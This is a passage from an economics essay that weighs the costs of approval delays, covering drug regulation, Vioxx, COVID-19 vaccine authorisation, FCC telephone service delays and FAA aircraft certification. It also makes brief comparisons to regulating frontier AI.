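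Other critics pointed out that new drugs had also become rarer abroad. One possible reason was research depletion, the idea that rapid progress after the Second World War had used up the easier discoveries. Depletion should have affected every country with a modern drug industry, so a comparison with Britain can help to isolate the law's effect. The United States introduced 1.13 new drugs for each British one in 1960–61 and 0.52 in 1966–71, a fall of more than half. Peltzman thought this comparison understated the effect, because most of the new British drugs came from firms that also sold in America, and the cost of American tests would have led them to drop some drugs altogether.

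In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) based a full study on the comparison with Britain, aiming to separate regulation from depletion and other explanations. According to Olson (2013), in *Eliminating the U.S. Drug Lag*, they too argued that the amendments had delayed or reduced new American drugs. Such a comparison controls for causes that the two countries share, but not for those that affected only one of them. For example, if American firms reacted to the law by launching drugs in Britain first, the British numbers would no longer show what would have happened without the law.

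The objection about misinformed buyers is harder to answer. Gieringer, who agrees with Peltzman that the law did more harm than good, doubts that sales are a good measure of health benefits, since worthless and even harmful patent medicines once made fortunes. Peltzman's reply depends on doctors learning within four years which drugs work. They can probably do that for a sleeping pill, but it is much harder with an illness that most patients get over anyway, because a useless drug will appear to work. Steady sales may then only show that nobody has found out. Peltzman also leaves out the money wasted on combination drugs, which mix existing ingredients, because he considered it too difficult to calculate. The medical association's experts criticised these drugs at length. Combinations and copies were far more numerous than new chemical entities, and their numbers also fell by about two-thirds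 after 1962, so the law may have saved consumers more than he estimated.

Peltzman has not changed his mind, and in 2005 he called the effectiveness requirement a public health disaster. The passage is reproduced in *Quotations*, a compilation of economists' views by advocates of looser drug regulation. He acknowledged that the deaths he had in mind were "counterfactual deaths", which nobody can connect directly to a regulator's mistake. The compilers found 35 economists who favour some loosening and three whose views point the other way. They were looking for support, but few economists seem to have opposed their view.

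### The drug lag

William Wardell of the University of Rochester compared when existing drugs arrived in the United States and in Britain, whereas Peltzman had to guess at drugs that never appeared. The drug lag is how much later a country gets a drug than others do.

According to the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group that collected the main figures, drugs introduced in both the United States and Britain between 1962 and 1965 reached the United States six months earlier on average. Those introduced from 1966 to 1971 reached Britain 15 months earlier. Wardell and his colleague Louis Lasagna also counted 98 drugs introduced in only one of the two countries between 1962 and 1971, 77 of them in Britain. Of the 204 new drugs introduced in the United States from 1977 to 1987, 114 were already available in Britain, and had been for more than five years on average.

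Launch dates are easy to check, and because the drug is the same in both countries, the comparison doesn't require guessing what firms might have invented. But a launch date also depends on when the company chose to apply and how quickly it ran its trials. A British firm, for example, may start at home. The average lag also gives a minor antihistamine the same weight as a drug that saves lives.

The lag alone also doesn't show whether the wait protected anyone. The researchers who compiled the 1977–87 figures found little difference between the two countries in how many drugs were withdrawn for safety reasons, and concluded that the delay had not protected patients from serious surprises. But Olson cites a later comparison by Abraham and Davis, who studied safety withdrawals from 1971 to 1992 and found that the FDA had delayed or kept out risky drugs that Britain had let in.

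### Beta blockers and the step from months to lives

The best-known estimate of deaths from the drug lag concerns beta blockers, heart drugs such as propranolol. In 1978 Wardell wrote that one of them, practolol, could be saving 10,000 American lives a year if doctors used it properly. The FDA suspected that several beta blockers might cause tumours and had asked for long-term animal studies. Its commissioner, Donald Kennedy, had argued that this caution protected Americans from a dangerous exposure. Wardell replied that the risks were trivial compared with the deaths the drugs could prevent.

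Practolol is an awkward example for both of them. It injured people in Britain, where patients made about 1,000 claims, 100 of them severe. The side effects came to light only after 250,000 patient-years of use, far more than any trial before approval would have covered. But according to Gieringer, nobody ever submitted practolol to the FDA, so the 10,000 deaths a year can't be attributed to a slow review of that drug, but at most to a system in which its maker did not apply.

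Gieringer's own example is timolol, another beta blocker. The FDA approved it in November 1981 for preventing second heart attacks, seven months after a trial had shown that it worked, and estimated that it could save 6,500 to 10,000 lives a year. At that rate, a seven-month delay amounts to roughly 4,000 to 5,800 deaths. Gieringer gets 45,000 to 70,000 by counting from 1974, when there was already some evidence that beta blockers prevented second heart attacks. His estimate is twelve times larger because of the earlier starting date, which relies on hindsight, since the evidence in 1974 was much thinner. Propranolol was also on sale for other conditions, so doctors could legally have given it to these patients, although many were reluctant to prescribe a drug for a use that the FDA had not approved.

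Estimates like this also depend on how many patients would have taken the drug. The Competitive Enterprise Institute calculated that the nine-and-a-half-month review of misoprostol, which prevents stomach ulcers caused by painkillers, led to 8,000 to 15,000 deaths. It multiplied the FDA's estimate of 10,000 to 20,000 deaths a year from such ulcers by the drug's reported effectiveness of 94% and the length of the review. That assumes the drug reaches everyone at risk, which the institute concedes may never happen. If it reached a quarter of them, the figure would be about 2,000 to 4,000.

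### Gieringer's totals

Gieringer, a policy consultant at Stanford, wanted an estimate that covered all drugs and did not depend on sales or a few famous cases. He took American death rates from 11 conditions, including high blood pressure, stroke and pneumonia, and consulted doctors and pharmacologists on how much of the decline between 1950 and 1977 was due to new drugs. He estimated that new drugs had reduced deaths by 50 to 102 a year per 100,000 people.

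His figures imply a population of about 200 million, so that makes 100,000 to 204,000 fewer deaths a year by the end of the period. Over the 27 years, the number of deaths prevented annually rose by an average of about 3,700 to 7,600 each year. If every drug had arrived a year late, about that many more people would have died each year, or 37,000 to 76,000 a decade. This is the same constant-lag formula as before, applied to lives instead of dollars.

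He then scaled the result to average review times of 8 and 19 months, both reported for important new drugs after recent FDA reforms. His lower estimates leave out tuberculosis because the main drugs for it predate 1950.

| Assumed delay | Lives lost per decade, lower estimate | Lives lost per decade, higher estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 21,000 | 51,000 |
| 12 months | 32,000 | 76,000 |
| 19 months | 51,000 | 120,000 |

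The highest figure is almost six times the lowest. The assumed delay accounts for a factor of about 2.4, and the medical judgements and the choice about tuberculosis together account for another factor of about 2.4.

The range doesn't reflect every problem with the totals. Most of the lives in the calculation were saved by drugs approved before 1962, when delays were short, as Gieringer himself says. He has therefore projected how many people would die if medicine kept improving at its 1950–77 pace and every improvement came 8 or 19 months late, rather than measured how many died because of the stricter law.

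Earlier approval might also have saved fewer people than Gieringer assumes. Drugs for high blood pressure account for a large part of the gains, and doctors underused them for more than a decade after the first approvals. In the early 1960s, only 12% of people with high blood pressure had it under control with treatment. After a national education campaign in the early 1970s, surveys reported 45% or more. If the campaign caused the increase, approving the drugs a year sooner would have changed little. On the other hand, Gieringer's totals leave out people who were disabled because a drug came late, and drugs that never reached the market.

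To estimate the benefits of approval, he listed drug accidents worldwide since 1950 that caused at least 100 deaths or disabling injuries. If the United States had suffered them at the same rate as other developed countries, it would have had about 1,000 more deaths and 8,000 more injuries over 30 years. He treated this as roughly one disaster on the scale of thalidomide every two or three decades, and estimated that approval prevents 5,000 casualties per decade, or 10,000 in the worst case.

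His comparison therefore sets deaths from delay against a mixture of deaths and injuries prevented. Counting only deaths would make approval look worse, since 1,000 deaths in 30 years is about 330 a decade. He also uses different baselines, measuring the benefit against foreign regulation and the cost against no waiting at all. This mismatch matters less than it may seem. Congress's General Accounting Office found that four out of five foreign countries approved drugs 6 to 18 months faster than the United States. Replacing his delays of 8 and 19 months with those figures would give a range of about 16,000 to 114,000.

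The more serious weakness is that the list of accidents includes only harm that somebody traced to a drug. Doctors noticed the cluster of phocomelia, the limb defect that thalidomide caused, because the condition is so rare. A popular drug that slightly raised the rate of heart attacks, as the painkiller Vioxx later did, could kill thousands of people without appearing on such a list. The list would also omit patients who died because they took a useless drug instead of a good one, and people who would have been harmed by drugs that firms abandoned because they expected the FDA to refuse them. Gieringer's figures make it plausible that long delays kill more people than famous disasters do, but we can't use them to calculate the ratio between all the harm from delay and all the harm that approval prevents.

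### When the United States began to go first

The lag shrank in the 1990s, after a 1992 law sped up American reviews. Companies launched 44 new chemical entities first in the United States between 1982 and 1992, and 156 between 1993 and 2003. First launches in the European Union fell from 260 to 151. Americans got drugs sooner, but their regulators could no longer rely on other countries to discover side effects first, as had happened with thalidomide. Regulators in a country where most frontier AI models are first released would likewise be unable to rely on other countries to discover the models' harms first.

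Olson tested whether this made drugs riskier for Americans. For drugs that the FDA approved from 1990 to 2004, she counted reports of serious reactions, hospitalisations and deaths in the first two years after approval. Drugs that had been sold abroad for longer before they reached the United States had fewer of these reports. Grabowski and Wang found the same pattern for 1993 to 2003, when serious adverse events were more common among drugs with a shorter lag. The wait therefore gave Americans some protection, because patients abroad were exposed to the risks first.

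Yet Olson also found that drugs launched first in the United States had fewer serious reactions than drugs launched first abroad. That surprised her, since these drugs had no foreign record. The result held when she analysed novel and less novel drugs separately, which counts against the explanation that companies were launching safe imitations of existing drugs in America first. She suggests that companies that launch first in the United States may have stronger applications, with better evidence or better drugs than the FDA's records show.

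If so, the finding reflects which drugs companies bring to America first, and does not mean that approving a given drug sooner makes it safer. Her data also come from reports by doctors and companies, which miss many reactions. They cover only drugs that the FDA approved, so they do not measure the harm it prevented by refusing others. Because she counted harms but not recoveries, her results can show that going first changed the risks of new drugs, but not whether patients were better off getting them earlier.

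## Faster drug reviews, Vioxx and the COVID-19 vaccines

In the late 1980s, new drugs waited an average of 28 months for FDA approval. Congress tried to shorten the wait with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. Companies would pay the FDA to review their applications, and in return the agency would use the money to hire more reviewers and would work to deadlines. The Act changed how fast the FDA worked but largely kept the legal standard for approving a new drug. Its record is therefore a better guide to the drawbacks of longer reviews than that of the 1962 amendments, which made the standard stricter and reviews slower at the same time.

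### Fees in exchange for deadlines

In 1993, a company paid $100,000 to submit an application with clinical data, plus yearly fees for each factory and product. By 2004 the application fee was $573,500, according to Philipson and colleagues. The FDA committed to reviewing 90% of priority drugs, those that promised a real advance over existing treatments, within six months, and 90% of standard drugs within twelve months. Congress cut the target for standard drugs to ten months in 1997.

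The agency can meet its deadline by refusing the drug or by sending the company a letter listing the problems it has to fix before approval. Approval therefore often takes longer than the deadline suggests.

If the FDA missed its deadlines, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees that paid its staff, according to *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012). Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) describes a related worry among the law's opponents, that the FDA would have a conflict of interest because it would depend on income from the companies whose products it judged.

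### The estimated gain

Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) wrote the best-known evaluation of the Act, *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*. In their statistical model, approval times, which had already been falling by about 2% a year, fell by 9–10% a year under the first version of the Act and by about 5% a year under the 1997 version. The average wait fell to 18.6 months and then to 16.1.

Philipson and colleagues then valued the time saved for 284 drugs with sales records by comparing each drug's sales with the same sales postponed. In their 2005 draft, sales discounted to 1992 at 3% a year were worth $1,149 billion with the Act and $1,134 billion without it, a difference of about $14 billion (the totals are rounded). They subtracted production costs, set at 20% of sales, and $0.9 billion in fees, which left companies about $11 billion better off. The two totals differ by about 1.3%,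 which at 3% a year corresponds to sales arriving roughly five months sooner.

The gain to patients is harder to estimate, because nobody knows how much more they would have paid. The lowest estimate assumes that companies charge each buyer the most they will pay, so patients gain nothing until the patent expires and cheap copies arrive. The highest assumes a single price and a straight-line demand curve. In the published version, producers gained $7–11 billion and consumers $7–20 billion, or $14–31 billion in total.

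Philipson and colleagues also express this total as 140,000 to 310,000 life-years. They got this range by dividing the dollar total by $100,000 per life-year, not by measuring how much longer patients lived. If the drugs saved many lives that their sales don't reflect, the true health gain was larger.

Faster reviews can also let unsafe drugs onto the market. About 2–3% of drugs left the market for safety reasons both before and after the Act, but withdrawals are so rare that a real change could easily have gone unnoticed. *Is the Food and Drug Administration Safe and Effective?* (Philipson and Sun, 2007) therefore calculated a worst case. It assumed that the nine drugs submitted under the Act and later withdrawn for safety reasons had helped no one and would never have reached the market without the Act. Based on deaths reported to the FDA, this gave a loss of about 56,000 life-years. The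 paper put the cost of reduced safety at $5.6–16.6 billion at most.

The margin between the gain and the loss depends on the value assigned to a life-year. If that value is $300,000 instead of $100,000, the 2005 draft's worst-case loss is $13.2 billion in 1992 terms, almost as much as the lowest published estimate of the gain. Mulligan writes that the study encouraged further loosening of drug regulation under George W. Bush and later in the Trump administration, when Philipson worked in the White House.

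### Counting the deaths from Vioxx

One of the nine drugs was Vioxx, an arthritis painkiller that Merck began selling in 1999 and withdrew in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks. The worst case included 1,349 deaths from Vioxx, a number taken from a database of reports that patients, doctors and companies send to the FDA when they suspect a drug has hurt someone. The FDA warns that the database can't show how common a side effect is.

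When an elderly patient with arthritis has a heart attack, few doctors will blame the painkiller. Reviews of such reporting systems have found that for some categories of drugs, 94% of harmful reactions go unreported. If that rate applied to Vioxx, the true number of deaths would be about 22,500.

In a 2005 study, David Graham, a drug-safety specialist at the FDA, and his colleagues used records from Kaiser Permanente, a large health plan in California, to compare heart attacks among patients prescribed Vioxx with those among patients on other painkillers. Scaled up by the number of American prescriptions, the results implied 88,000 to 140,000 extra heart attacks. At a fatality rate of 44%, that makes 38,720 to 61,600 deaths.

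A recalculation published in 2024 applies the method of Philipson and colleagues to these deaths. It uses the same average of 16.2 years of life lost per death, the same two values for a life-year and the same discount rates of 3% and 9%.

| Death count | Deaths | Life-years lost | Cost in 1992 terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary reports | 1,349 | 21,815 | $1–5 billion |
| Graham, lower figure | 38,720 | 627,264 | $32–146 billion |
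| Graham, higher figure | 61,600 | 997,920 | $51–232 billion |

Even the highest estimate of the Act's gain, $31 billion, is less than the lowest cost of Vioxx based on Graham's figures. The net loss is $1 billion with the lowest cost and $201 billion with the highest. The $1 billion figure favors the Act, because it discounts the deaths at 9%, while the $31 billion gain, at least in the 2005 draft, assumes a 3% rate. With 3% for both and $100,000 per life-year, the smallest loss is about $18 billion. None of these figures include people who survived their heart attacks.

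### How firm are Graham's figures?

Sandra Kweder, a senior FDA official, dismissed the estimate as the product of a mathematical model, saying "These are not real deaths." She was right that nobody had counted 38,720 deaths. The estimate assumes that one health plan's patients resembled those in the rest of the country. Doctors also had not assigned the drugs at random, so if they gave Vioxx to frailer patients, the drug would not have caused all of the difference in heart attacks. On the other hand, some of the painkillers in the comparison may also have harmed the heart, which would make Vioxx look safer than it was.

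Graham's lower figure could be somewhat too high without changing the result. At $100,000 per life-year and a 3% discount rate, about 25,000 deaths are enough to cancel the $31 billion. That death toll is 36% below his lower figure and about 18 times the number in the voluntary reports.

The other inputs are also uncertain. The 16.2 years are based on the ages of people in the voluntary reports and on the assumption that each would have had a normal life expectancy, though people who have heart attacks are often already ill. The calculation also leaves out any benefits of Vioxx. Merck designed it to be easier on the stomach than older painkillers, which caused ulcers that killed 10,000 to 20,000 Americans a year, according to the FDA estimate behind the misoprostol figures. If Vioxx prevented some of those deaths, an analyst should subtract them.

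### Would a slower review have stopped it?

The recalculation attributes all the Vioxx deaths to the Act, with the caveat that the FDA might have approved the drug anyway. This attribution matters more than the uncertainty about Graham's figures.

Merck submitted Vioxx on 23 November 1998, and the FDA approved it on 20 May 1999. The first strong warning sign came in 2000, when a large trial found more heart attacks among patients on Vioxx than among those on an older painkiller. A review of 28 months, the average before the Act, would have ended in early 2001, when the FDA would have had those results. But approval times were already falling, and priority drugs like Vioxx moved faster than others, so without the Act the decision would probably still have come well before 2001. A review five months longer than the actual one would have ended in October 1999, before the trial reported. In 2002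 the FDA added a warning to the label and left Vioxx on the market, so a reviewer who had seen the trial might have approved the drug with the same warning.

Suppose a slower review would only have postponed Vioxx by five months, and Merck would still have withdrawn it in September 2004. The drug was on sale for about 64 months, so the delay would have prevented at most 8% of its use, and less if few people took it at first. Eight percent of the cost is about $2.5–18 billion, so the Act has a net gain under most assumptions.

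If the FDA would have refused Vioxx outright without the Act, the Act is responsible for the full cost of Vioxx. Between these extremes, the Act's expected cost is the cost of Vioxx multiplied by how much the Act raised the chance of approval. If Vioxx cost $232 billion, an increase of 13 percentage points offsets the largest estimate of the gain. If it cost $32 billion, the increase would have to be about 96 points.

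Leaving out rare disasters like Vioxx would make almost any approval system look safe. If a mistake of this size happens once in twenty years, an evaluation covering ten years has about an even chance of missing it, and one that happens to include it will overstate the average harm. One case is not enough to estimate how often such mistakes happen. The 2024 recalculation is also lopsided, because it uses epidemiology to measure the harm from one drug and sales to measure the benefits of all the others. A fair account would look for lives saved in medical records too, for instance among AIDS patients, whose drugs had some of the shortest approval times. The Vioxx case does show that an agency can save a few months on each of several hundred drugs and lose the entire gain through one bad approval, if enough people take the drug.

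### Approvals just before the deadline

Carpenter and colleagues tried to find out whether the Act made such mistakes more likely by looking at when approvals happened. For 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008, they estimated the chance of approval in each month of the review, given that the FDA had not already approved the drug. For priority drugs under the six-month deadline, this chance was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and about twelve times as high as in the eighth. For standard drugs, it jumped in month 12, then in month 10 after Congress shortened the deadline, a shift that is hard to explain except by the deadline itself.

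They then followed 337 drugs approved from 1993 to 2007. For drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline, the odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons were 6.92 times as high as for other drugs, and the odds of a new black-box warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label, were 3.27 times as high. These ratios are imprecise because few drugs are withdrawn. The standard errors imply a range of about 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals and 1.2 to 8.7 for the warnings.

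Carpenter and colleagues suspect that haste does the most harm at the end of the review, when the FDA consults outside advisers and writes the label. Drugs reviewed under the deadlines went to advisory committees less often than earlier drugs had. In a 2003 government survey, FDA staff worried that they had too little time to debate applications. Some of the people the law was meant to help came to regret the speed. One AIDS activist said that campaigners and officials had helped "unleash drugs with well-documented toxicities onto the market".

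Reviewers can approve easy cases early, so the drugs still undecided as the deadline approaches may be riskier to begin with, which weakens the comparison. The researchers adjusted for the disease, the company's experience and the drug's novelty, but they could not observe every concern the reviewers had. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli dispute the safety result in *Time Enough for Safety*. They report clear errors in the data and missing variables, and find that with both corrected, the link between deadlines and safety problems is neither robust nor statistically significant.

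Vioxx fits the pattern, since its approval came three days before the six-month mark. If the deadline alone explained the ratio of 6.92, about six in seven withdrawals among such drugs would not have happened without it, and most of the harm from Vioxx would be attributable to the Act. At the bottom of the range, the share would be about one in three. If Schick and colleagues are right, there may be no effect. There is good evidence that deadlines change when officials decide, but the evidence that they make the decisions worse is disputed.

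Carpenter and colleagues accept that faster access may have been worth any harm the deadlines did. Their finding matters for how a deadline is designed, because an authority that loses money for late decisions but not for hasty ones has a reason to approve a doubtful product on the last day. Allowing extensions for specific unanswered questions would weaken that incentive but cause some delay.

### What a later COVID-19 vaccine would have cost

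The FDA reviewed the first COVID-19 vaccines in weeks. Pfizer applied for emergency authorisation on 20 November 2020 and received it on 11 December. Moderna applied on 30 November and received it on 18 December. Emergency authorisation requires less evidence than full approval. The harm from waiting is easier to estimate for these vaccines than for most drugs, because thousands of people were dying every week of the disease they prevented.

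The $0.47 trillion quoted earlier is Mulligan's simpler estimate of what a further six months of delay would have cost the United States. He multiplies half a year by 500,000 COVID-19 deaths a year, a vaccine effectiveness of 90% against death, and his reduced value of $2.1 million per death.

His other method includes what people gave up to avoid infection. Let E be people's exposure to the virus, U(E) the value of the activities that expose them, and t the health cost of each unit of exposure. The net benefit of a vaccine is then:

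change in U(E) − change in t × E

A vaccine lowers t, so people go out more. Some of them still fall ill, but they can return to work and school and spend time with others. If everyone had already balanced the risk of going out against its value, the benefit would be roughly the fall in t at the old level of exposure, which is what the simpler method measures.

To estimate U(E), Mulligan starts from his earlier estimate that shutting down all non-essential activity for six months costs $4.3 trillion and reduces private production by 25.4%. He then assumes that a vaccine's arrival raises production by 3%, 5% or 10% and cuts deaths by a third, a half or two-thirds. He chose these values as plausible and did not measure them. The totals range from $0.68 trillion to $2.05 trillion, and the assumed rise in production accounts for 59% to 91% of each.

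Mulligan offers two explanations for why the second method gives a larger answer. One of his inputs may be wrong, or people may have been more careful than a value of $2.1 million per death would justify, as he thinks schools were. The two methods largely agree when he uses his unadjusted value of $9.8 million, with the simpler one giving $2.2 trillion and the other about $1.3–3.3 trillion. Whether people were too careful therefore depends on how one values the lives of old people.

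Both calculations assume the vaccine reached everyone at once. Mulligan justifies this by arguing that a delay in approval postpones every later stage equally. The simpler method also applies the 90% reduction to all deaths, including those of people who refused the vaccine. If a quarter of the deaths would have been among people who refused, the $0.47 trillion falls to about $0.35 trillion.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from faster approval. The six months are a round number that Mulligan invites readers to rescale. In March 2020, the head of the government's infectious-disease institute predicted a vaccine in a year to a year and a half, so its arrival in December was three to nine months early. But the government also spent $20 billion on development, manufacturing and advance orders. Money and luck with the science explain part of the lead, since a faster review would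 not have helped until a vaccine was ready.

### The gap between Britain and the United States

Britain authorised the Pfizer vaccine on 2 December 2020, nine days before the United States. British reviewers had been examining each batch of data as it arrived. The FDA reanalysed the raw trial data and held a public meeting of outside advisers the day before it decided.

Under Mulligan's simpler method, each day of delay caused about 1,230 deaths and $2.6 billion in costs, or about 11,000 deaths and $23 billion for nine days. This estimate assumes every American received the vaccine nine days later than they would have if the FDA had authorized it on the same date as Britain. Whether that is true depends on which step limited the pace of vaccination.

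Suppose that factories have 3 million doses in stock and make another million a day, and that clinics can inject them as fast as they arrive. If officials take nine days to authorise the vaccine, doses accumulate in the meantime, but clinics then use up the stock and soon catch up. If we treat each dose as protecting one person, the delay loses about 67 million days of protection. If 250 million people had each been vaccinated nine days later, the loss would have been 2,250 million days, over thirty times as much. The difference in deaths would be less than thirtyfold, because the first doses go to the people most likely to die.

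Stockpiling during a review helps only if the slowest step can go ahead before the decision. Factories can fill vials before then, but vaccination has to wait for approval. If clinics are the slow step, they start nine days late and work at the same pace, so nearly everyone waits nine days longer.

The United States had some of both problems. Mulligan's figure of 14 million doses by the end of December comes from a newspaper report on how far vaccinations had fallen short of the government's goals. For much of early 2021, doses were scarce, so the programme had a chance to make up for a late start. The true cost of the nine days was therefore probably well below $23 billion, though the authorisation dates alone aren't enough to work out how far below.

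By contrast, Britain's later authorisation of the Moderna vaccine did practically no harm to British patients. The United States authorised it on 18 December and Britain on 8 January, but Moderna had no doses for Britain until the spring. Multiplying the British death rate by the three-week gap would therefore greatly overstate the deaths caused by the delay.

When nearly everyone gets a vaccine, even a rare fatal side effect can also cancel the benefit of authorising it sooner. If authorising nine days sooner saves 11,000 lives, a side effect that kills one in every 22,500 people would cancel that gain once 250 million had been vaccinated. Pfizer's trial gave the vaccine to about 22,000 people, so on average it would have included about one such death, which reviewers could hardly have told apart from a death from another cause. Nine more days with the same data would not have helped them.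 Only more people or longer follow-up could have revealed the problem, and in practice most of that evidence came from monitoring the public during the rollout, which could have been stopped before it reached 250 million people.

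## Telephones and aircraft: approval outside medicine

Delays to new telephone services seldom cause deaths, so economists measure their cost by what customers would have paid for the services. For decades, American telephone companies needed permission from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), and often from state regulators, to offer a new service. In *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications*, Hausman (1997) estimated how much customers lost while two services were delayed.

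### Why voicemail and mobile phones came late

In 1981 AT&T, which then ran most of the country's local networks, applied to offer voice messaging, a mailbox at the telephone exchange. The FCC feared the company would subsidise the new service with income from its local monopoly, and told it to run the two separately. AT&T said the redesign this required would take three years and add substantial costs. A few months later, the court judgment that broke up AT&T barred its former local companies from offering voice messaging. The court lifted the ban in 1988, and the companies launched the service in 1990. Hausman estimates the delay at five to seven years in his detailed account, but at about ten in his introduction.

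Mobile phones were delayed longer, by seven to ten years according to Hausman, who blames the FCC's indecision. He considers the technology ready in the early 1970s, but the first American service opened in Chicago in late 1983. In between, the FCC could not decide whether to give AT&T an exclusive right, exclude it in favour of smaller firms, or let them all compete. It finally settled on two licences per city.

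In both cases the FCC was worried about competition, not about whether a product was dangerous. Hausman complains that it never compared that worry with the loss to customers. He estimates that the cross-subsidy it feared from voice messaging would have cost consumers less than $100,000, against a gain of over $1 billion a year. These cases therefore show how much delay can cost, but they provide little evidence on whether a safety review is worth its cost.

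### Valuing years without sales

No American could subscribe to a mobile phone network in 1975, so there are no sales for that year to analyse. Hausman used demand after launch instead. He treated a missing service as one whose price is so high that nobody buys it, and calculated how much customers gained when the price fell from that level to the actual one. He then assumed that customers would have gained as much, or some fraction of it, in the years before launch.

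The calculation depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage change in sales when the price rises by 1%. Hausman compared prices and subscriber numbers across the 30 largest American cities from 1989 to 1993, adjusting for income, population and commuting time, and estimated an elasticity of −0.51 for mobile phones. At that elasticity, a 10% rise in price would have reduced the number of subscribers by only about 5%. For voice messaging, the estimate, based on data from 18 states, was −1.61.

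His estimates of the yearly loss, in 1994 dollars, depend on what he assumes about the missing years:

| Service | Assumed market in the missing years | Loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| Voice messaging | Same as in 1994 | $1.27 billion |
| Voice messaging | Price 50% higher | $1.1 billion |
| Mobile phones | Same as in 1994 | $49.8 billion |
| Mobile phones | Price 50% higher | $33.5 billion |
| Mobile phones | Price 50% higher, demand halved | $16.7 billion |

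Hausman puts the total loss from the mobile phone delay at closer to $100 billion.

### A shortcut from revenue to consumer surplus

Hausman (2003), in *Sources of Bias and Solutions to Bias in the Consumer Price Index*, gives a simpler method that needs only revenue and the elasticity. Imagine a straight demand curve through the current price and quantity. If a 1% rise in price cuts sales by 0.5%, the price has to rise by 200% to cut them to zero. In general it has to rise by the current price divided by the elasticity (ignoring the minus sign). As in Peltzman's study, consumer surplus is the triangle above the price, so it equals half the quantity sold times that rise:

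consumer surplus ≈ revenue ÷ (2 × price elasticity in absolute value)

With revenue of $10 billion and an elasticity of 0.5, the surplus is 10 ÷ (2 × 0.5), or $10 billion a year. An elasticity of 0.25 would double it to $20 billion, and an elasticity of 2 would reduce it to $2.5 billion.

The shortcut reproduces Hausman's cautious estimates. Mobile phone revenue of about $24 billion a year gives a surplus of about $24 billion. For voice messaging, 16 million subscribers paying about $8 a month spend $1.5 billion a year, which gives a surplus of about $480 million. Both results are well below the main figures in the table, which assume a curved demand line.

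The formula counts only what the new product adds beyond existing substitutes. If customers have a good substitute, many give up the new product when its price rises, so the elasticity is high and the surplus the formula gives is smaller. An elasticity below 1 usually describes a whole market. A single seller facing such demand could earn more by raising its price, because it would lose few customers, so it would keep doing so until the elasticity reached at least 1. On a straight demand curve, a product from one profit-maximising seller therefore gives its customers a surplus of at most half its revenue. A company that keeps prices low to win customers could give them more.

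### How far to trust the telephone figures

The elasticity is uncertain even with good data. Hausman's standard error for mobile phones implies an elasticity of roughly 0.17 to 0.84. With those values, the formula gives a surplus of $14 billion to about $70 billion.

The shape of the demand curve matters as much. A straight line gives a minimum estimate of the surplus if the true curve flattens as the price falls, as demand curves usually do. *Estimating the Benefits of New Products* (Diewert and Feenstra, 2022) compares the straight line with a curve whose elasticity is the same at every price. With an elasticity of 2, that curve gives four times the surplus of the straight line, and with an elasticity of 5 it gives two and a half times. At 1 or below, the surplus is infinite, because a few buyers would pay any price. Hausman had this problem with mobile phones, and got a finite estimate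 of $49.8 billion only by measuring the gain from 1985 prices instead of from a price at which nobody buys.

Ariel Pakes, an economist who commented on the study when it appeared, objected that any such estimate relies on demand at prices nobody has observed. He still found the straight-line figures believable, since he could easily imagine a business customer who valued a mobile phone at more than $100 a month. Hausman thought the straight line too cautious. He calculated that it implied no customers above $97 a month, although some cities charged $125, and he raised his minimum from $24 billion to $31 billion. The $97 looks like an arithmetical slip, because his 2003 formula gives a cut-off of about $145. If so, the $24 billion needs no correction.

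A larger doubt is whether many people would have bought mobile service in the missing years. Gregory Rosston, then the FCC's deputy chief economist, pointed out that a handset cost $2,600 in 1983 and $250 in 1991, so a price only 50% above the 1994 level was far too low. Spread over three years, as in Hausman's calculation, a $2,600 handset adds $72 a month to the service price of about $49. On the straight-line demand curve, raising the monthly cost from $49 to $121 shrinks the yearly surplus from $24 billion to about $1.5 billion, even before adjusting for inflation. The $1.5 billion figure is probably too low, since a straight line leaves out the keenest buyers and an earlier launch might have brought handset prices down sooner. But handsets also became cheaper because chips did, which an earlier licence would not have changed.

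Foreign launches also suggest a shorter delay. Japan's first commercial network opened in 1979 and the Scandinavian one in 1981, two to four years before Chicago's. Japanese and Scandinavian regulators may have been slow too, so the technology could have been ready before 1979, but these dates make a ten-year delay less plausible.

Rosston also argued that an earlier decision might have left customers with a monopoly instead of two competing networks, since the FCC was planning a single operator per city in the mid-1970s. He suggested that the FCC might have withheld voice messaging as leverage to make the telephone companies open their networks to rivals. Hausman replied that this treated consumers as pawns.

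Other omissions make the estimates too low. Hausman left out the companies' profits, and Pakes pointed out that the estimates also exclude services that firms never develop because they expect a long wait. *Telecommunications Regulation and New Services* measured a similar effect in Indiana. When the state loosened its regulation, the telephone company created new services at three times the old rate, and approval delays nearly disappeared. The study counts services without estimating their value, so a minor calling feature weighs as much as voicemail.

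Forecasts made before launch are even less reliable than estimates made afterwards. Around the time of its break-up, AT&T predicted about 1 million mobile phone subscribers by 1999, but there were already 42 million by the end of 1996. Even a regulator who carefully weighed the cost of delay in 1975 could have been wrong by a factor of forty.

### How an aircraft gets its certificate

Amodei chose aircraft certification as the model for frontier AI. In the United States, a manufacturer may not sell a new airliner for passenger service until the FAA has issued a type certificate, which approves the design. The manufacturer applies early in development. It then agrees with the FAA which safety rules apply, and the FAA writes special conditions for any feature that existing rules do not cover. They also agree how the manufacturer will prove compliance with each rule, by calculation, laboratory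 test or flight test. For example, engineers load the wing to 150% of the greatest force they expect in service, and the manufacturer must show that a full cabin can empty in 90 seconds through half the exits. FAA pilots fly the aircraft before the agency issues the certificate. The factory and each finished aircraft need separate approvals.

Some requirements are too strict to test directly. A failure that would destroy the aircraft must be "extremely improbable", which engineers conventionally take to mean less than once in a billion flight hours. One aircraft would take more than 100,000 years to fly that many hours, so manufacturers calculate the risk from the failure rates of individual parts and from assumptions about which parts can fail at once and how pilots will react.

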